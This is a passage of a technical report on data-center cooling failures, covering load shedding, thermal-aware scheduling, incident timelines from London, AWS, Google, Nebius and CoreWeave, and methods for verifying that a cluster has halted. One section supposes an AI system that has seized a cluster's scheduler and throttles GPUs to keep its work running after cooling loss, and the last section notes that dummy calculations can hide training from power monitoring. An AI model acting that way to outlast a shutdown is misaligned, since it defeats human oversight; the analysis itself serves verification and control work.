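| 3 min | 4 min | 5 min |

If shedding cuts the load to a quarter, each minute of delay before it happens shortens the running time by three minutes. Staff who need three minutes to notice the alarm and agree on a response gain very little, so an operator who relies on load shedding should automate it.

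After a loss of flow, even automatic load shedding has to act within seconds. Sunkara's 10 kW server uses up a 30 K temperature margin in 36 seconds. Cutting its power to 2.5 kW after 10 seconds extends that time to nearly two minutes, but doing so after 30 seconds extends it to only 54 seconds. The chips may overheat sooner.

A moderate power cap can also increase the total work a cluster finishes before it overheats. With the 30% cut in GPU power from the inference example, the hall lasts 260 seconds instead of 209. Running at 92% of normal output for that time, the cluster completes as much work as it would in 239 seconds at full speed, 14% more than it would without the cap.

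### Managing computing and cooling together

Most data centers control their computing and cooling separately. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, usually has no temperature data, and the cooling controls usually have no information about the next job. In 2026, several groups published ways to connect the two, mainly to save energy and avoid throttling.

In Sunkara's method, the job scheduler gives the cooling controller 20 to 60 seconds' notice of each new job's type and size. The controller can then increase the coolant flow before the heat arrives, but only if there is spare flow. In 120 paired simulations, this reduced the share of time that servers spent above their throttling temperature from 45% to 19%, while the pumps did about 25% more work.

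Lu and colleagues' scheduler for air-cooled inference adjusts the computing as well as the cooling. It sets the room temperature before a job starts. While the job runs, it predicts how long until each GPU throttles, and changes the clock speed and the amount of work per step to prevent this. It reduced throttling by up to 92.9%. Even with air at up to 48 °C, fewer than 0.7% of requests missed their response-time targets. Air that hot would normally be a sign of a serious cooling failure, so this is the most direct evidence that good scheduling can keep a service running on poor cooling.

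Abera and Chen's controller also decides how many servers stay on and how many GPUs share each model. Using records of real requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, they report that it cut computing energy by 24.2%, cooling energy by 31.2% and average GPU temperature by 17%, with little effect on response times.

A scheduler can also choose which jobs to slow down. Colangelo and colleagues simulated sets of 100 training jobs that had to cut their combined GPU power by 30%. Their method used ordinary GPU readings to estimate how sensitive each job was to a power cut, then cut the less sensitive jobs more. Cutting every job equally produced less output than the best possible allocation, and their method recovered 63% of the difference.

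Other researchers have worked on the models that such control needs. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) recommends that designers model a data center's electrical and thermal behavior together. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) simulates sites that use both air and liquid cooling. It notes that because a building can absorb some heat, operators can vary the cooling for a while without affecting the computing.

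### What a scheduler could keep running

These methods would work equally well for an AI system that had gained control of the scheduler. If a cluster lost only part of its cooling, the system could run the GPUs more slowly, or shut most of them down, to keep its most important work running.

A cluster could still train or run large models with little cooling. If the 10 MW cluster lost 90% of its cooling and the rest could reach the right racks, the remaining 1 MW would support seven GB200 racks at full power. These hold 504 GPUs, as many as the Lablup cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter model. Running a finished model takes far less cooling, since an eight-GPU server like the one that ran the 480-billion-parameter model produces roughly a thousandth of the 10 MW cluster's heat.

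A small part of the cluster might keep running for hours after a complete loss of heat rejection, provided the pumps keep running and the network equipment stays cool enough. If the scheduler can switch servers off and leaves only 1% of the load running, the 50 tonnes of water take nearly six hours to warm by 10 K. If it can only pause jobs, the idle machines warm the water by the same amount in 14 to 17 minutes.

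If coolant flow stops completely, the scheduler has far fewer options, because pausing the jobs on dense servers delays their shutdown by a minute or two at most. Switching the servers off in time would protect the hardware but also end the computation. Only machines cooled another way, such as air-cooled servers elsewhere in the cluster, could keep running.

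## Testing the estimates against the London failures of July 2022

On July 19, 2022, the temperature in London reached a record 40 °C, and cooling failed at data centers run by Google, Oracle and a hospital trust. Where the times are known, the computers kept running for 2 to 3.5 hours after the first warning. The earlier estimates were minutes for a hall that loses all heat rejection and seconds for a dense rack that loses coolant flow. The London halls lasted longer mainly because they lost only part of their cooling and their racks probably produced much less heat.

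### Google

Google's London cloud region has three zones, and Google designs its regional services to survive the loss of one. The failure began in one of the buildings that host the first zone. The table gives the sequence of events in London time, taken from Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022).

| London time | Event |
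|---|---|
| July 19, 14:33 | Staff receive an alert about two cooling systems |
| 15:02 | Engineers begin looking for ways to respond |
| 16:06 | Google stops 42% of the region's preemptible machines |
| 17:13 | About 38% of the zone's disk volumes become unavailable |
| 18:05 | Engineers decide to power down the building's servers |
| 22:13 | The cooling works again and staff begin restoring services |
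| July 20, 04:18 | Most of the virtual machines start to come back |
| 12:28 | Google has restored its cloud services |
| July 21, 05:20 | Google closes the incident |

A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that customers use as if it were a separate computer. Google may stop preemptible virtual machines at short notice. It stopped them to reduce the heat in the failing zone and to free space in the other two zones for work that had to move. Because the machines were spread across all three zones, stopping them removed less heat from the failing building than one might expect from the 42% figure.

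It was not enough, and two hours later Google shut down the whole building. This stopped about 35% of the zone's virtual machines, while the zone's other buildings and the other two zones kept running. Google later promised to develop ways to reduce the heat in a single data center in steps, so that it would need full shutdowns less often.

Some of these times are uncertain. Google's preliminary report, published two days after the outage, attributed it to two separate chiller failures in the hot weather. It put the start of the cooling trouble at 12:30, two hours before the alert in the final report, and the power-down at 17:04. Several services failed between 17:13 and 17:35, which fits the earlier power-down time. Staff may have switched off some equipment around 17:00 and the rest an hour later.

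A mistake in Google's response spread the outage beyond the building. At the start of the incident, engineers meant to route internal traffic away from the failing zone but routed it away from all three zones in the region. Google's regional storage services, which keep copies of customers' data in several zones, could no longer reach any copy of some files. Google corrected the routing at 20:35.

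The errors in Cloud Storage, the main file service, affected 24% of customer projects in the region. They lasted from 15:18 to 16:54, ending before Google powered down the building, which suggests that heat was not the direct cause. Google also found that an outdated method of placing data copies had left some data in storage clusters that all depended on the same building.

Vertex AI's online prediction service, which customers use to get answers from their AI models, had a raised error rate from 18:00 to 23:11. It recovered five hours before most of the virtual machines came back, so it was probably using other servers by then. This fits the earlier point that inference can often continue when part of a cluster stops.

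Repairing the cooling took about four hours after the power-down, but restoring the services took another 14. Staff had to start the underlying systems in a careful order. Engineers also corrected conflicting records by hand for about 0.6% of the zone's virtual machines, finishing on the morning of July 21.

### Oracle

Oracle published much less about its failure. In a summary quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues*, Oracle wrote that two cooler units failed when they had to run above their design limits. The data center warmed up, and some computing equipment went into "protective shut down".

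Oracle's staff probably switched off at least some of the equipment themselves, although that phrase could mean that the machines switched themselves off at a temperature limit. In an earlier notice, quoted by DCD, Oracle said that equipment "needed to be powered down" to prevent uncontrolled hardware failures. Computer Weekly's *UK heatwave sparks cooling system meltdown* quotes Oracle describing this as a step it had taken to limit long-term effects on customers.

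The start time is also unclear. BornCity's *Heat wave brings Google and Oracle cloud to its knees in UK* (2022) reproduces a status notice that gives 13:10 UTC (14:10 in London). Computer Weekly and IT Brew give about 1 p.m., probably because they read the UTC time as London time. DCD puts the first problems at around 17:00, which may be when customers noticed them.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Oracle suffer outages in UK from record-breaking heatwave* (2022), Oracle reported at 22:28 that it had restored its services, although repairs to the cooling continued. By 04:57 the next morning the cooling was back to normal, but one service still had problems. IT Brew dates the end of the outage to 11:00. Recovery therefore took 8 to 21 hours from the start, depending on what counts as recovered.

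### Guy's and St Thomas'

The most detailed account is Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), a hospital trust's review of its own failure. The trust, part of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), had a data center at each of the two hospitals in its name. Together the data centers supported 371 IT systems, including patient records and prescriptions. Each was the other's backup, but they were less than two miles apart and both overheated on the same afternoon.

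The data center at Guy's had four air conditioners, installed in 2006, that released their heat through condensers on a nearby roof. The company that serviced them told the trust that they were designed for outdoor temperatures up to 32 °C but could run above that for short periods. They had kept working at 38 °C in 2019.

On July 19, the first high-temperature alert came at 11:29, when the room reached 26 °C. At 12:18 a high-pressure switch tripped and stopped one of the air conditioners, which can happen when the outdoor air is hot. The trust recorded a general air-conditioning failure at 12:50, with 17 trips in 40 minutes. There were only four units, so some probably restarted between trips and kept providing a little cooling.

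Staff began a controlled shutdown of some equipment at 13:34, but the room kept warming. It had reached 45 °C by 14:10, when an engineer started hosing the condensers with cold water, and was at 50.3 °C six minutes later. Some network equipment overheated and stopped. The room was back to a normal temperature by 17:20, and the data center was operational by 09:15 the next day.

The data center at St Thomas' had newer cooling equipment, specified for outdoor temperatures of up to 45 °C. But its condensers stood in a covered space where they drew in some of their own hot exhaust. In 2018, after an air conditioner had tripped in hot weather, a contractor recommended moving the condensers. The trust improved the airflow but did not move them. On July 18, with 37 °C outdoors, the room stayed at or below 26.5 °C. The next day the room reached 36.2 °C.

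Unlike at Guy's, the cooling at St Thomas' never failed completely, and the recorded room temperature stayed below the equipment's 40 °C limit. Even so, disks in the main storage system began to fail at 14:22. The system grouped its disks in sets of 20 to 22 and could recover from losing at most two disks in a set.

The trust concluded that old equipment, dry air and heat had probably combined to cause the failure, but could not tell how much each contributed. The room may also have been hotter than the records show. One shelf of other equipment had reported 43 °C at 13:06, and email alerts stopped working around the time of the 36.2 °C reading.

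The trust found that its staff could have reduced the damage by acting sooner. They had planned to hose the condensers at St Thomas', but a broken hose connector delayed them. At Guy's they had no such plan and had trouble finding a water supply on the roof. A request for £195,000 to replace the air conditioning at Guy's had been under review since March. Responsibility for the two rooms was divided among several departments and outside companies, which may have confused the response.

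Recovery took about six weeks, and most of the work had nothing to do with cooling. The automatic backup between the two sites did not work properly after both failed, so staff had to extract and copy files by hand. The instructions for restoring the systems were on one of the damaged disks. The manufacturer needed about four weeks to supply replacement storage, and only a few employees knew the old systems well enough to guide the work. Most clinical systems were restored by the end of August. The trust ended its emergency response on September 21, after an unrelated cyberattack on a supplier had added to the disruption.

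Hospital staff worked on paper in the meantime, and the trust sent some emergency patients to other hospitals. In the two weeks after the failure, outpatient appointments fell to 84% of their usual July level and planned surgical admissions to 71%. By the time of the review, the trust had found no deaths or severe harm caused by the outage.

The trust found one case of moderate harm. Staff canceled a pancreas transplant because they could not get blood tests and other results quickly enough to monitor the patient safely after surgery. The donor pancreas went unused, but the patient later had a successful transplant. The trust also recorded 20 cases of low harm, mostly short delays and minor medication errors.

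The hotter room, at Guy's, reached 50 °C but was running again the next morning, while the damage at St Thomas', where the highest recorded room temperature was 36 °C, took weeks to repair. The controlled shutdown at Guy's may have protected some of the equipment there, but the storage at St Thomas' was also near the end of its life.

### Comparing the times

The table measures each interval from the first recorded warning or, for Oracle, from the start time in its status notice.

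| Site | Starting point | Time to first load reduction | Time to shutdown | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14:33 | 1 h 33 min | 3 h 32 min | 21 h 55 min |
| Oracle | 14:10 | not reported | not reported | 8 to 21 h |
| Guy's | 11:29 | 2 h 5 min | gradual, from 2 h 5 min | 21 h 46 min for the data center |
| St Thomas' | 12:05 | none recorded | 2 h 17 min, when disks began to fail | about 6 weeks for most clinical systems |

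These intervals depend heavily on the starting point. If Google's cooling began to fail at 12:30, its servers ran for about five and a half hours before the 18:05 shutdown. At Guy's, staff began to reduce the load only 44 minutes after the general air-conditioning failure, although the first alert had come more than an hour before that. The shortest estimates in the earlier sections start from a complete loss of cooling, but neither the first alert nor the first trip marks one.

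### Why these hours are not limits for GPU racks

The trust cooled its rooms with air. Google and Oracle did not publish their rack densities or say how they cooled their servers, but cloud data centers in 2022 mostly used air cooling and racks that produced less than a tenth as much heat as a GB200 rack.

As far as the published accounts show, none of the sites lost the flow of liquid past its chips, so the London failures cannot be used to test the estimates for a loss of flow.

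The London times do, however, allow a rough check of the formula for partial cooling loss. Suppose Google's building had matched the earlier example, a 10 MW hall with 50 tonnes of water. With no cooling, the water would have warmed by 10 K in 3.5 minutes. For that to take 3 hours 32 minutes, the remaining cooling would have had to remove 98.4% of the heat. With 500 tonnes of water, it would have had to remove about 84%.

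Google's building surely differed from this example, and its walls and metal would have absorbed some heat. Even so, such a long delay makes sense only if most of the cooling kept working, or if the temperature leveled off and staff waited for a repair.

The room at Guy's took about 80 minutes to reach 45 °C after the general failure at 12:50. In Khankari's results for air-cooled rooms, those with 5 kW cabinets reached 46 °C in about two minutes or less. The intermittent cooling at Guy's probably accounts for much of the difference, and a lower rack density may account for some of it. Staff had also begun switching equipment off before the room reached 45 °C.

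The 3 hours 32 minutes also partly reflects how long Google's engineers took to decide to power down the servers, which the heating formulas cannot predict. They did so to prevent damage and a longer outage. The servers might have kept running for some time if nobody had intervened, and a more cautious team might have shut them down an hour earlier.

The evidence on outdoor equipment is more useful for other sites, because a chiller or condenser faces the same weather whatever kind of computer it cools. Arup, an engineering firm the trust hired after the failure, gave a rule of thumb for chillers. Those installed before 2010 are likely to begin failing at 35 °C and stop working above 40 °C. Newer ones should run normally up to 40 °C and fail above 45 °C.

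The air conditioners at the two hospitals roughly fit this pattern. The older units at Guy's worked at 38 °C but failed at 40 °C, while the newer ones at St Thomas' mostly kept running. Arup expects London to pass 40 °C about once every three years by 2050, so planners there should treat such a day as a normal design condition.

A slow human response would be a bigger problem in a GPU hall. Google took 93 minutes from the alert to its first load reduction. The 10 MW hall with 50 tonnes of water would last 14 minutes after losing two of its five chillers. At full load, it would last 93 minutes only if the cooling shortfall were about 4% or less. With a larger shortfall, the hall would exceed the limit before a team responding at Google's pace had stopped any jobs.

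## Testing the estimates against failures since 2023, including GPU clouds

Between August 2023 and November 2026, cooling failures stopped computers at data centers serving Microsoft, the futures exchange operator CME Group, Amazon, Google, Nebius and CoreWeave. The companies involved published times for four of these failures. In those cases, the first machines stopped between about half an hour and a little over two hours after the cooling did, much later than the few minutes calculated for a dense hall.

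Of the six sites, only CoreWeave's definitely has liquid-cooled GPU racks, and CoreWeave has not said how quickly the racks stopped. The estimate that such racks throttle within seconds of losing coolant flow is therefore still based on the Binghamton test and arithmetic.

### Four failures at CoreWeave's US-EAST-15A

CoreWeave rents out GPUs, mostly for AI work. At a site it calls US-EAST-15A, it has air-cooled servers and liquid-cooled servers with B200 GPUs, in a building that another company runs. CoreWeave reported cooling trouble there four times from October 22 to November 26, 2026. Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* (2026) reproduces the company's notices about the two October failures.

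| Time of notice (UTC) | What CoreWeave reported |
|---|---|
| October 22, 21:32 | The site has lost both utility feeds, and staff are working to restore power and cooling |
| October 23, 00:05 | Generators are running and the cooling is back, but some racks have a cooling-related hardware fault |
| October 23, 03:06 | Power is back; air-cooled servers are restarting first and the B200 servers will follow |
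| October 23, 21:05 | Most capacity is back, but some racks still need work, including coolant servicing |
| October 25, 00:43 | The cooling has failed again and more racks are shutting down |
| October 25, 02:06 | The site has lost utility power again and is running on generators |
| October 26, 04:27 | Power is back and most of the affected servers are running |
| November 3, 05:43 | All affected capacity is back |

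None of these notices gives the time a rack stopped. The start time listed for the outage is the time of the first notice, and both feeds had already failed by then. Some notices also came long after the events. CoreWeave announced the return of power on October 26, but later wrote that the supply had been stable since 05:28 the previous day, 23 hours before the announcement.

It is also unclear what stopped the racks. According to the closing notice, the power loss caused an "emergency power-off on some racks". The racks' own protection may have shut them down in response to heat or an electrical fault, or staff may have switched them off.

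The B200 racks probably shut down within two or three minutes if the CDU pumps lost power along with the feeds, but they could have run for longer if the pumps had batteries. The notices fit either case. The coolant servicing suggests that the failure affected the rack loop, but CoreWeave didn't say whether coolant had leaked, overheated or taken in air.

The cause of the second failure is uncertain too. CoreWeave reported the loss of cooling 83 minutes before it confirmed the loss of utility power. Cooling specialists investigated at the site while the utility looked into the power supply, but the closing notice mentions only the power loss. Since the site had working generators, the cooling should have been able to restart unless something in the plant or in the switch to generators also failed.

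CoreWeave's first notice on November 20 reported a cooling fault in part of the site and disruption to storage, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). The company had already powered down some computers to reduce the heat. It did not say how many, or whether this kept the others running. It closed the incident after 17 hours and 39 minutes.

Six days later, cooling failed for liquid-cooled GPU servers in one hall. Staff and suppliers were already on site, according to the notice that outages.live copied at 13:30 UTC, one minute after the listed start. The failure therefore probably began earlier, unless those crews were still there from the previous week. CoreWeave named no air-cooled servers or other halls, which suggests that a cooling failure can stop one group of racks while nearby racks keep running.

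A week later, on December 3, outages.live still listed the incident as open. According to its latest status, which was already a week old, the cooling was working again and staff were restoring power in batches, with no estimate of when they would finish. Some or all of the servers may have returned during that week.

### Nebius: a GPU cloud that published its timings

Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) is far more detailed. At about 08:30 UTC on August 19, 2026, a storm disabled the building management system at the data center hosting the company's us-central1 region, and the chilled-water loop shut down. The management system also monitored the building, so neither Nebius nor the facility's operator got an alarm from it.

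Nebius's dashboards showed the temperature rising from about 09:15, but nobody had set an alert on that measurement. GPU over-temperature alerts began to build up around 09:40, along with faults in the network connecting the GPUs. Engineers received their first page at 10:15. Between about 10:40 and 11:00, the power systems in several racks tripped because of the heat, and the air entering the servers peaked at 58.5 °C.

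Nebius had no practical chance to shed load in a controlled way. By the time staff considered it, about a quarter of the affected servers had shut down. The facility's engineers switched the cooling to manual control at 11:15, and someone opened the racks' rear doors to let out heat. The temperature began to fall half an hour later. By 12:26 the rear-door cooling units were working again, so at least some of the racks had water-cooled doors like those the Binghamton researchers tested.

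The failure interrupted only about a third of the region's running virtual machines. The others had no outside connection for nearly two hours because the racks with the region's network gateways had lost power. Some of these virtual machines probably stalled, since the storage they used had also failed. An outside observer could have concluded that the whole region had stopped, even though many of its machines were still on.

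### Voltage dips in the Netherlands and Sydney

On July 15, 2026 (Pacific time), a 3-millisecond voltage drop reached a data center in the Netherlands that Google uses for some of its cloud services. The chiller controller went offline and the chilled-water pumps stopped. Google Cloud (2026) gives the times in the table, counted here from the voltage drop.

| Time after the drop | Event |
|---|---|
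| 0 | The chilled-water pumps stop and do not restart |
| 8 min | Monitoring reports high temperatures and network switch failures |
| 41 min | Network switches pass 60 °C |
| 1 h 8 min | Six storage clusters shut themselves down |
| 1 h 20 min | Google's engineers get an alert about the hall's temperature |
| 2 h 5 min | The hall reaches 44 °C, above the safe limit for the machines |
| 2 h 36 min | Staff begin shutting down servers and network equipment |
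| 3 h 31 min | Staff have shut down every machine they can reach |
| 4 h 41 min | The cooling has fully recovered |

Most of the backup power worked. The site has diesel rotary UPS units, which use a spinning mass to keep the current flowing while a diesel engine starts. One unit failed to take its load, which included three rows of equipment. Two of those rows switched to the other power feed, but the third lost power when its overload protection tripped. Other machines still had power but stopped because of the heat.

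The chillers also kept power but shut down because no water was flowing through them. The spare cooling source was unavailable because of construction work. Staff eventually restored the flow by running the pumps manually. Google Cloud reported that the facility team then put the chiller controllers on a portable UPS.

Microsoft had a similar failure in Sydney on August 30, 2023, and Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) reproduces the timeline. Five chillers failed to restart two minutes after a voltage sag. Monitoring detected storage and database failures 1 hour 49 minutes after the sag. At 2 hours 53 minutes, the chillers were still off despite several attempts to restart them, and Microsoft decided to shut down the equipment in both affected halls.

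The two halls shared seven chillers, five in use and two on standby, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The sag stopped all five, and only one standby chiller worked, which left about a fifth of the normal cooling. The water then became too warm to restart the other chillers until staff shut down servers and let it cool. Wild described the same problem in Sydney and may have meant this incident.

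Microsoft blamed part of the delay on having too few people on site and temporarily raised the night team from three to seven. Michael Hughes, a Microsoft vice president, later said in a briefing that the three were only the people available to reset the chillers, Data Center Dynamics reported. More staff might not have solved the problem, because the chillers had also failed to signal their pumps to start. The heat damaged some storage hardware, and technicians had to test components one at a time.

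A fault inside the backup system can have the same effect. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research center, describe how a failed uninterruptible power supply (UPS) stopped every chiller and water pump serving its data center. Staff switched off computers to reduce the heat. The laboratory had three sets of cooling equipment and, at the time of the presentation, had not worked out why they all stopped.

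These cases show that a brief power disturbance can stop computing by stopping the cooling. Batteries keep the computers running, but the cooling stops and fails to restart. In the Netherlands, a disturbance of 3 milliseconds, shorter than the 5 that Lin and colleagues had warned about, left Google's services down or impaired for almost 15 hours. Most dips do not stop computing, because well-designed cooling equipment restarts by itself. In both the Netherlands and Sydney, the restart failed and the spare cooling was unavailable or inadequate.

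### Chiller failures in Virginia and Illinois

At 7:20 p.m. Eastern time on May 7, 2026, several chillers failed at once in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) hall in Northern Virginia. The best timings come from a customer, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) reports that nearly all trading stopped at 7:48 p.m., 28 minutes after the chillers failed.

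Coinbase doesn't say which machine or service failed and halted trading at that moment. If the cause was a rack shutting down from heat, as seems likely, the first racks lasted 28 minutes or less. Others lasted much longer. The program that matches buyers with sellers ran on five servers in the same building, and AWS terminated three of them at 9:29 p.m., more than two hours after the failure.

That program needed a majority of its five servers to agree on every trade, so, like a synchronous training job, it stopped even though two of them still worked. Coinbase had placed the servers close together for speed and had no automatic way to move the program elsewhere.

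AWS attributed the failures to "the loss of power during a thermal event" in a statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. Coinbase calls this a thermal-safety shutdown, which suggests that the heat came before the power loss, but neither company says whether automatic protection or staff cut the power. AWS had restored power to some of the equipment by 12:12 a.m. Eastern time, nearly five hours after the chillers failed, according to Quartz (2026).

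The cause of the chiller failure is unknown. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* noted that AWS had recently added a lot of AI equipment, which produces more heat, in the region, but that the company had not said whether this contributed.

A cooling failure at CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped CME's trading in oil, gold, interest rates and other products for more than 10 hours on November 28, 2025. The cooling system was overloaded in freezing weather because staff and contractors had not properly drained the cooling towers beforehand, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail.

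CyrusOne says the site never lost power, so this is a clear case of a loss of cooling alone stopping an important computer system. Neither company said how long the machines ran after the cooling problem began. CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it because its information suggested the outage would be short.

### Comparing the failures with the calculated times

Times in the table run from the first recorded loss of cooling or, for the Netherlands and Sydney, from the voltage dip. The table leaves out the row in the Netherlands that stopped for electrical reasons.

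| Failure | Trigger | Cooling | Time to first shutdown | What stopped the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Sydney, August 2023 | Voltage sag | Chilled water | About 1 h 49 min or less | Equipment failures, then staff |
| CyrusOne, Illinois, November 2025 | Undrained cooling towers in a freeze | Chillers and cooling towers | Not reported | Not reported |
| AWS, Virginia, May 2026 | Chillers failed, cause unknown | Chillers | Probably 28 min or less | Thermal-safety shutdown |
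| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | 3 ms voltage drop | Chilled water | 1 h 8 min | Storage protection, then staff |
| Nebius, August 2026 | Storm | Chilled water and rear-door units | About 2 h 10 min | Protection in servers and rack power systems |
| CoreWeave, October 2026 (two failures) | Loss of utility power | Liquid and air | Not reported | "Emergency power-off", by staff or automatic protection |
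| CoreWeave, November 20, 2026 | Cooling fault, cause unknown | Liquid and air | Not reported | Staff, at least in part |
| CoreWeave, November 26, 2026 | Cooling fault, cause unknown | Liquid | Not reported | Not reported |

All the reported times are for losses of chillers or chilled water, so they test only the whole-hall estimates. The earlier example, a 10 MW hall with 50 tonnes of water, warms by 10 K in 3.5 minutes if it loses all heat rejection. The real halls warmed much more slowly. If Google's hall started at 25 °C, it took 125 minutes to warm by 19 K, which would take the example hall under 7 minutes.

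Low power density probably explains much of this difference. The affected services in the Netherlands were storage, databases and ordinary virtual machines, and two of the three services had only 29 customers between them. Like the Binghamton test room, a hall that draws little power for its size has more water, metal and concrete to absorb each kilowatt of heat.

Nebius's hall is harder to explain, because GPU servers usually draw a lot of power. Its dashboards showed no temperature rise for 45 minutes after the chilled-water loop shut down. A 10 MW hall would need about 645 tonnes of stored cool water to last that long, if the racks warmed the water by 10 K. Perhaps the site had a large tank or the hall was only partly full. The cooling may also have faded gradually instead of stopping at 08:30, which Nebius gives only as an approximate time.

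The gap is similar for Sydney, even after allowing for the one chiller that worked. With a fifth of its cooling left, the example hall would warm by 10 K in 4.4 minutes, but Microsoft's monitoring detected the first failures after 109 minutes.

Another reason for the gap is that machines often keep running beyond their design limits. The air entering Nebius's hottest servers was 58.5 °C, more than 26 °C above the 32 °C that ASHRAE allows for its A1 class, yet most of the region's virtual machines survived. The calculated time is therefore the earliest a cluster is likely to stop, and computing may continue after it. Operators who want to protect equipment still need to act before that time runs out.

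The failures support the earlier warning that a cluster can lose its storage or network before its processors overheat. In the Netherlands, the storage clusters shut down nearly an hour before the hall reached 44 °C. Storage was also among the first equipment to fail in Sydney, and CoreWeave had reports of storage trouble when it posted its first notice on November 20.

People usually acted only after heat had stopped some machines. In the Netherlands, the storage clusters shut down automatically 88 minutes before staff began a general shutdown, which took 55 minutes. Microsoft decided to shut down machines 64 minutes after the first storage alerts. These responses were about as slow as Google's in London in 2022, and would be too slow for a dense GPU hall.

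CoreWeave or its facility provider could probably test the estimate for a loss of coolant flow with data they already have: the time the pumps stopped, the GPU temperatures and the time each rack switched off.

### Why the published record is biased

Operators mostly disclose cooling failures that interrupt customers' work. They usually have no reason to report a failure if a spare chiller starts or staff fix the fault in time. An estimate of the share of cooling failures that stop a data center would therefore be much too high if it were based on disclosed cases alone.

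Pingoru's *Network Nebraska incident* (2025) is a rare published example of a site that seems to have kept running. On August 5, 2025, a chilled water problem at 1623 Farnam, a data center building in Omaha, raised air temperatures and humidity to the high end of their normal ranges. The incident lasted 30 hours, and Network Nebraska, which had equipment there, classed it as minor. The notice mentions no shutdown.

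*Cooling outage impacting HPC cluster* (2026), a notice from the University of Wisconsin's Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC), reports that CHTC lost many of its research cluster's servers overnight in June 2026. In August, another cooling outage took down most of the cluster. In its short notices, CHTC gave neither the cause nor the time between losing cooling and losing the servers.

The missing cases could bias the times in either direction. Sites that keep running for hours on partial cooling rarely appear, which makes halls seem to fail sooner than they usually do. But the fastest events may be missing too. If a liquid-cooled cluster throttled for 20 seconds while a spare pump started, its users would see only a brief slowdown, and its operator would have little reason to post a notice.

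Companies that train AI models on their own clusters have even less reason to publish reports of cooling failures, because a failure may delay a training job without affecting any outside customer. Some of the densest liquid-cooled clusters are probably missing from the record.

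## Confirming a halt and estimating how long it lasts

A cluster can stop all its jobs while every machine stays switched on, ready to resume within seconds. To confirm a halt, an authorized operator or inspector therefore has to establish that the machines are off by checking rack power, coolant temperatures and network traffic, and then inspecting the equipment in person. A cluster that shut down undamaged usually takes several hours to a day to restart, but repairs can take weeks. The AI model normally survives in both cases because storage drives keep their data without power.

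### Rack power

Power draw is the quickest sign of a halt to check, but an idle GPU still draws some power. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports 72 W for an H100 with no program loaded and 122 W with one loaded but doing nothing. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports 72.5 W for the first case. Filling the GPU's memory with up to 64 GB of data made no measurable difference to power draw, so a power meter can't show whether a model is still in memory.

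Idle GPUs don't necessarily drop to the lower power level by themselves. In a test reported in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), power and clock speed were still high 34 minutes after the work stopped, because a program was still loaded. The paper's energy figure for the newer B200 works out to about 218 W per GPU, or 16 kW for a rack of 72.

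The rest of the rack adds to this. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with 83,000 GB200 GPUs and budgets 100 W for each main processor and 580 W for each switch chip. If a rack's 36 processors and 18 switch chips kept drawing that much, the whole idle rack would use about 30 kW, a quarter of its full load. That is at the top of the 20% to 25% range that Mughees and colleagues reported for whole facilities.

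A throttled rack is hard to tell from a busy one by power draw alone. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured B200 and B300 GPUs running image-processing models at full speed and found that they drew 36% to 97% of their rated power, depending on the model. A rack at half power may therefore be throttling or just running a job that uses the chips inefficiently. The GPUs' temperatures and clock speeds usually show which.

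High power draw doesn't prove that a cluster is doing useful work. Meta's cluster can run dummy calculations that draw up to 800 W per GPU, to avoid sudden swings in demand on the grid. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a similar hardware feature in GB300 racks. When a job ends abruptly, the GPUs keep drawing power, which then tapers off. An inspector who reads the meter right after a stop may have to wait for the power to fall.

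A fast meter can sometimes show that training is still running. The GPUs pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They used simulated data and assumed that the rhythm reached the meter unchanged. Meta completely removed the rhythm from a large training cluster by running dummy calculations, so a steady reading is not evidence that training has stopped.

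An inspector needs a meter between the backup supply and the racks, because a meter on the grid connection can read zero while batteries or generators run the whole cluster. Ardestani and colleagues found that readings from the racks' own power supplies are too high, and that sensors in the panels feeding several racks are more accurate. But the inspector can't tell from a panel reading which of those racks is still on.

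### The heat-balance check

Coolant temperatures provide a check that doesn't depend on electrical meters. The heat that coolant carries out of a rack is:

power = flow × specific heat × temperature difference

QCT's *Advanced Liquid Cooling for NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 Systems* gives a coolant flow of up to 130 liters per minute, which is about 2.2 kg per second. A kilogram of the water and glycol mix takes about 3,900 joules to warm by 1 K, so at that flow the coolant carries away 8.5 kW for each kelvin of temperature difference between the rack's outlet and inlet. If all the heat from a 120 kW rack enters the liquid, the difference is 120 / 8.5 = 14 K.

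| State of the rack | Power | Temperature difference at 130 L/min |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | 120 kW | 14 K |
| Throttled to half power | 60 kW | 7 K |
| All jobs paused, machines on | 24–30 kW | 2.8–3.5 K |
| One of 18 compute trays working, the rest off | about 6 kW | 0.7 K |
| Off | 0 | 0 |

A real GB200 rack releases about 13% of its heat into the air, so its full-load reading would be nearer 12 K.

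The temperature difference means little unless the inspector also knows the flow, because some cooling units slow their pumps when the load falls. An idle rack drawing 30 kW at 33 liters per minute would show the same 14 K difference as a fully loaded rack at 130 liters per minute. If the pumps have stopped, the coolant carries no heat out and the check doesn't work, so the inspector has to rely on the power meters until someone restarts the pumps.

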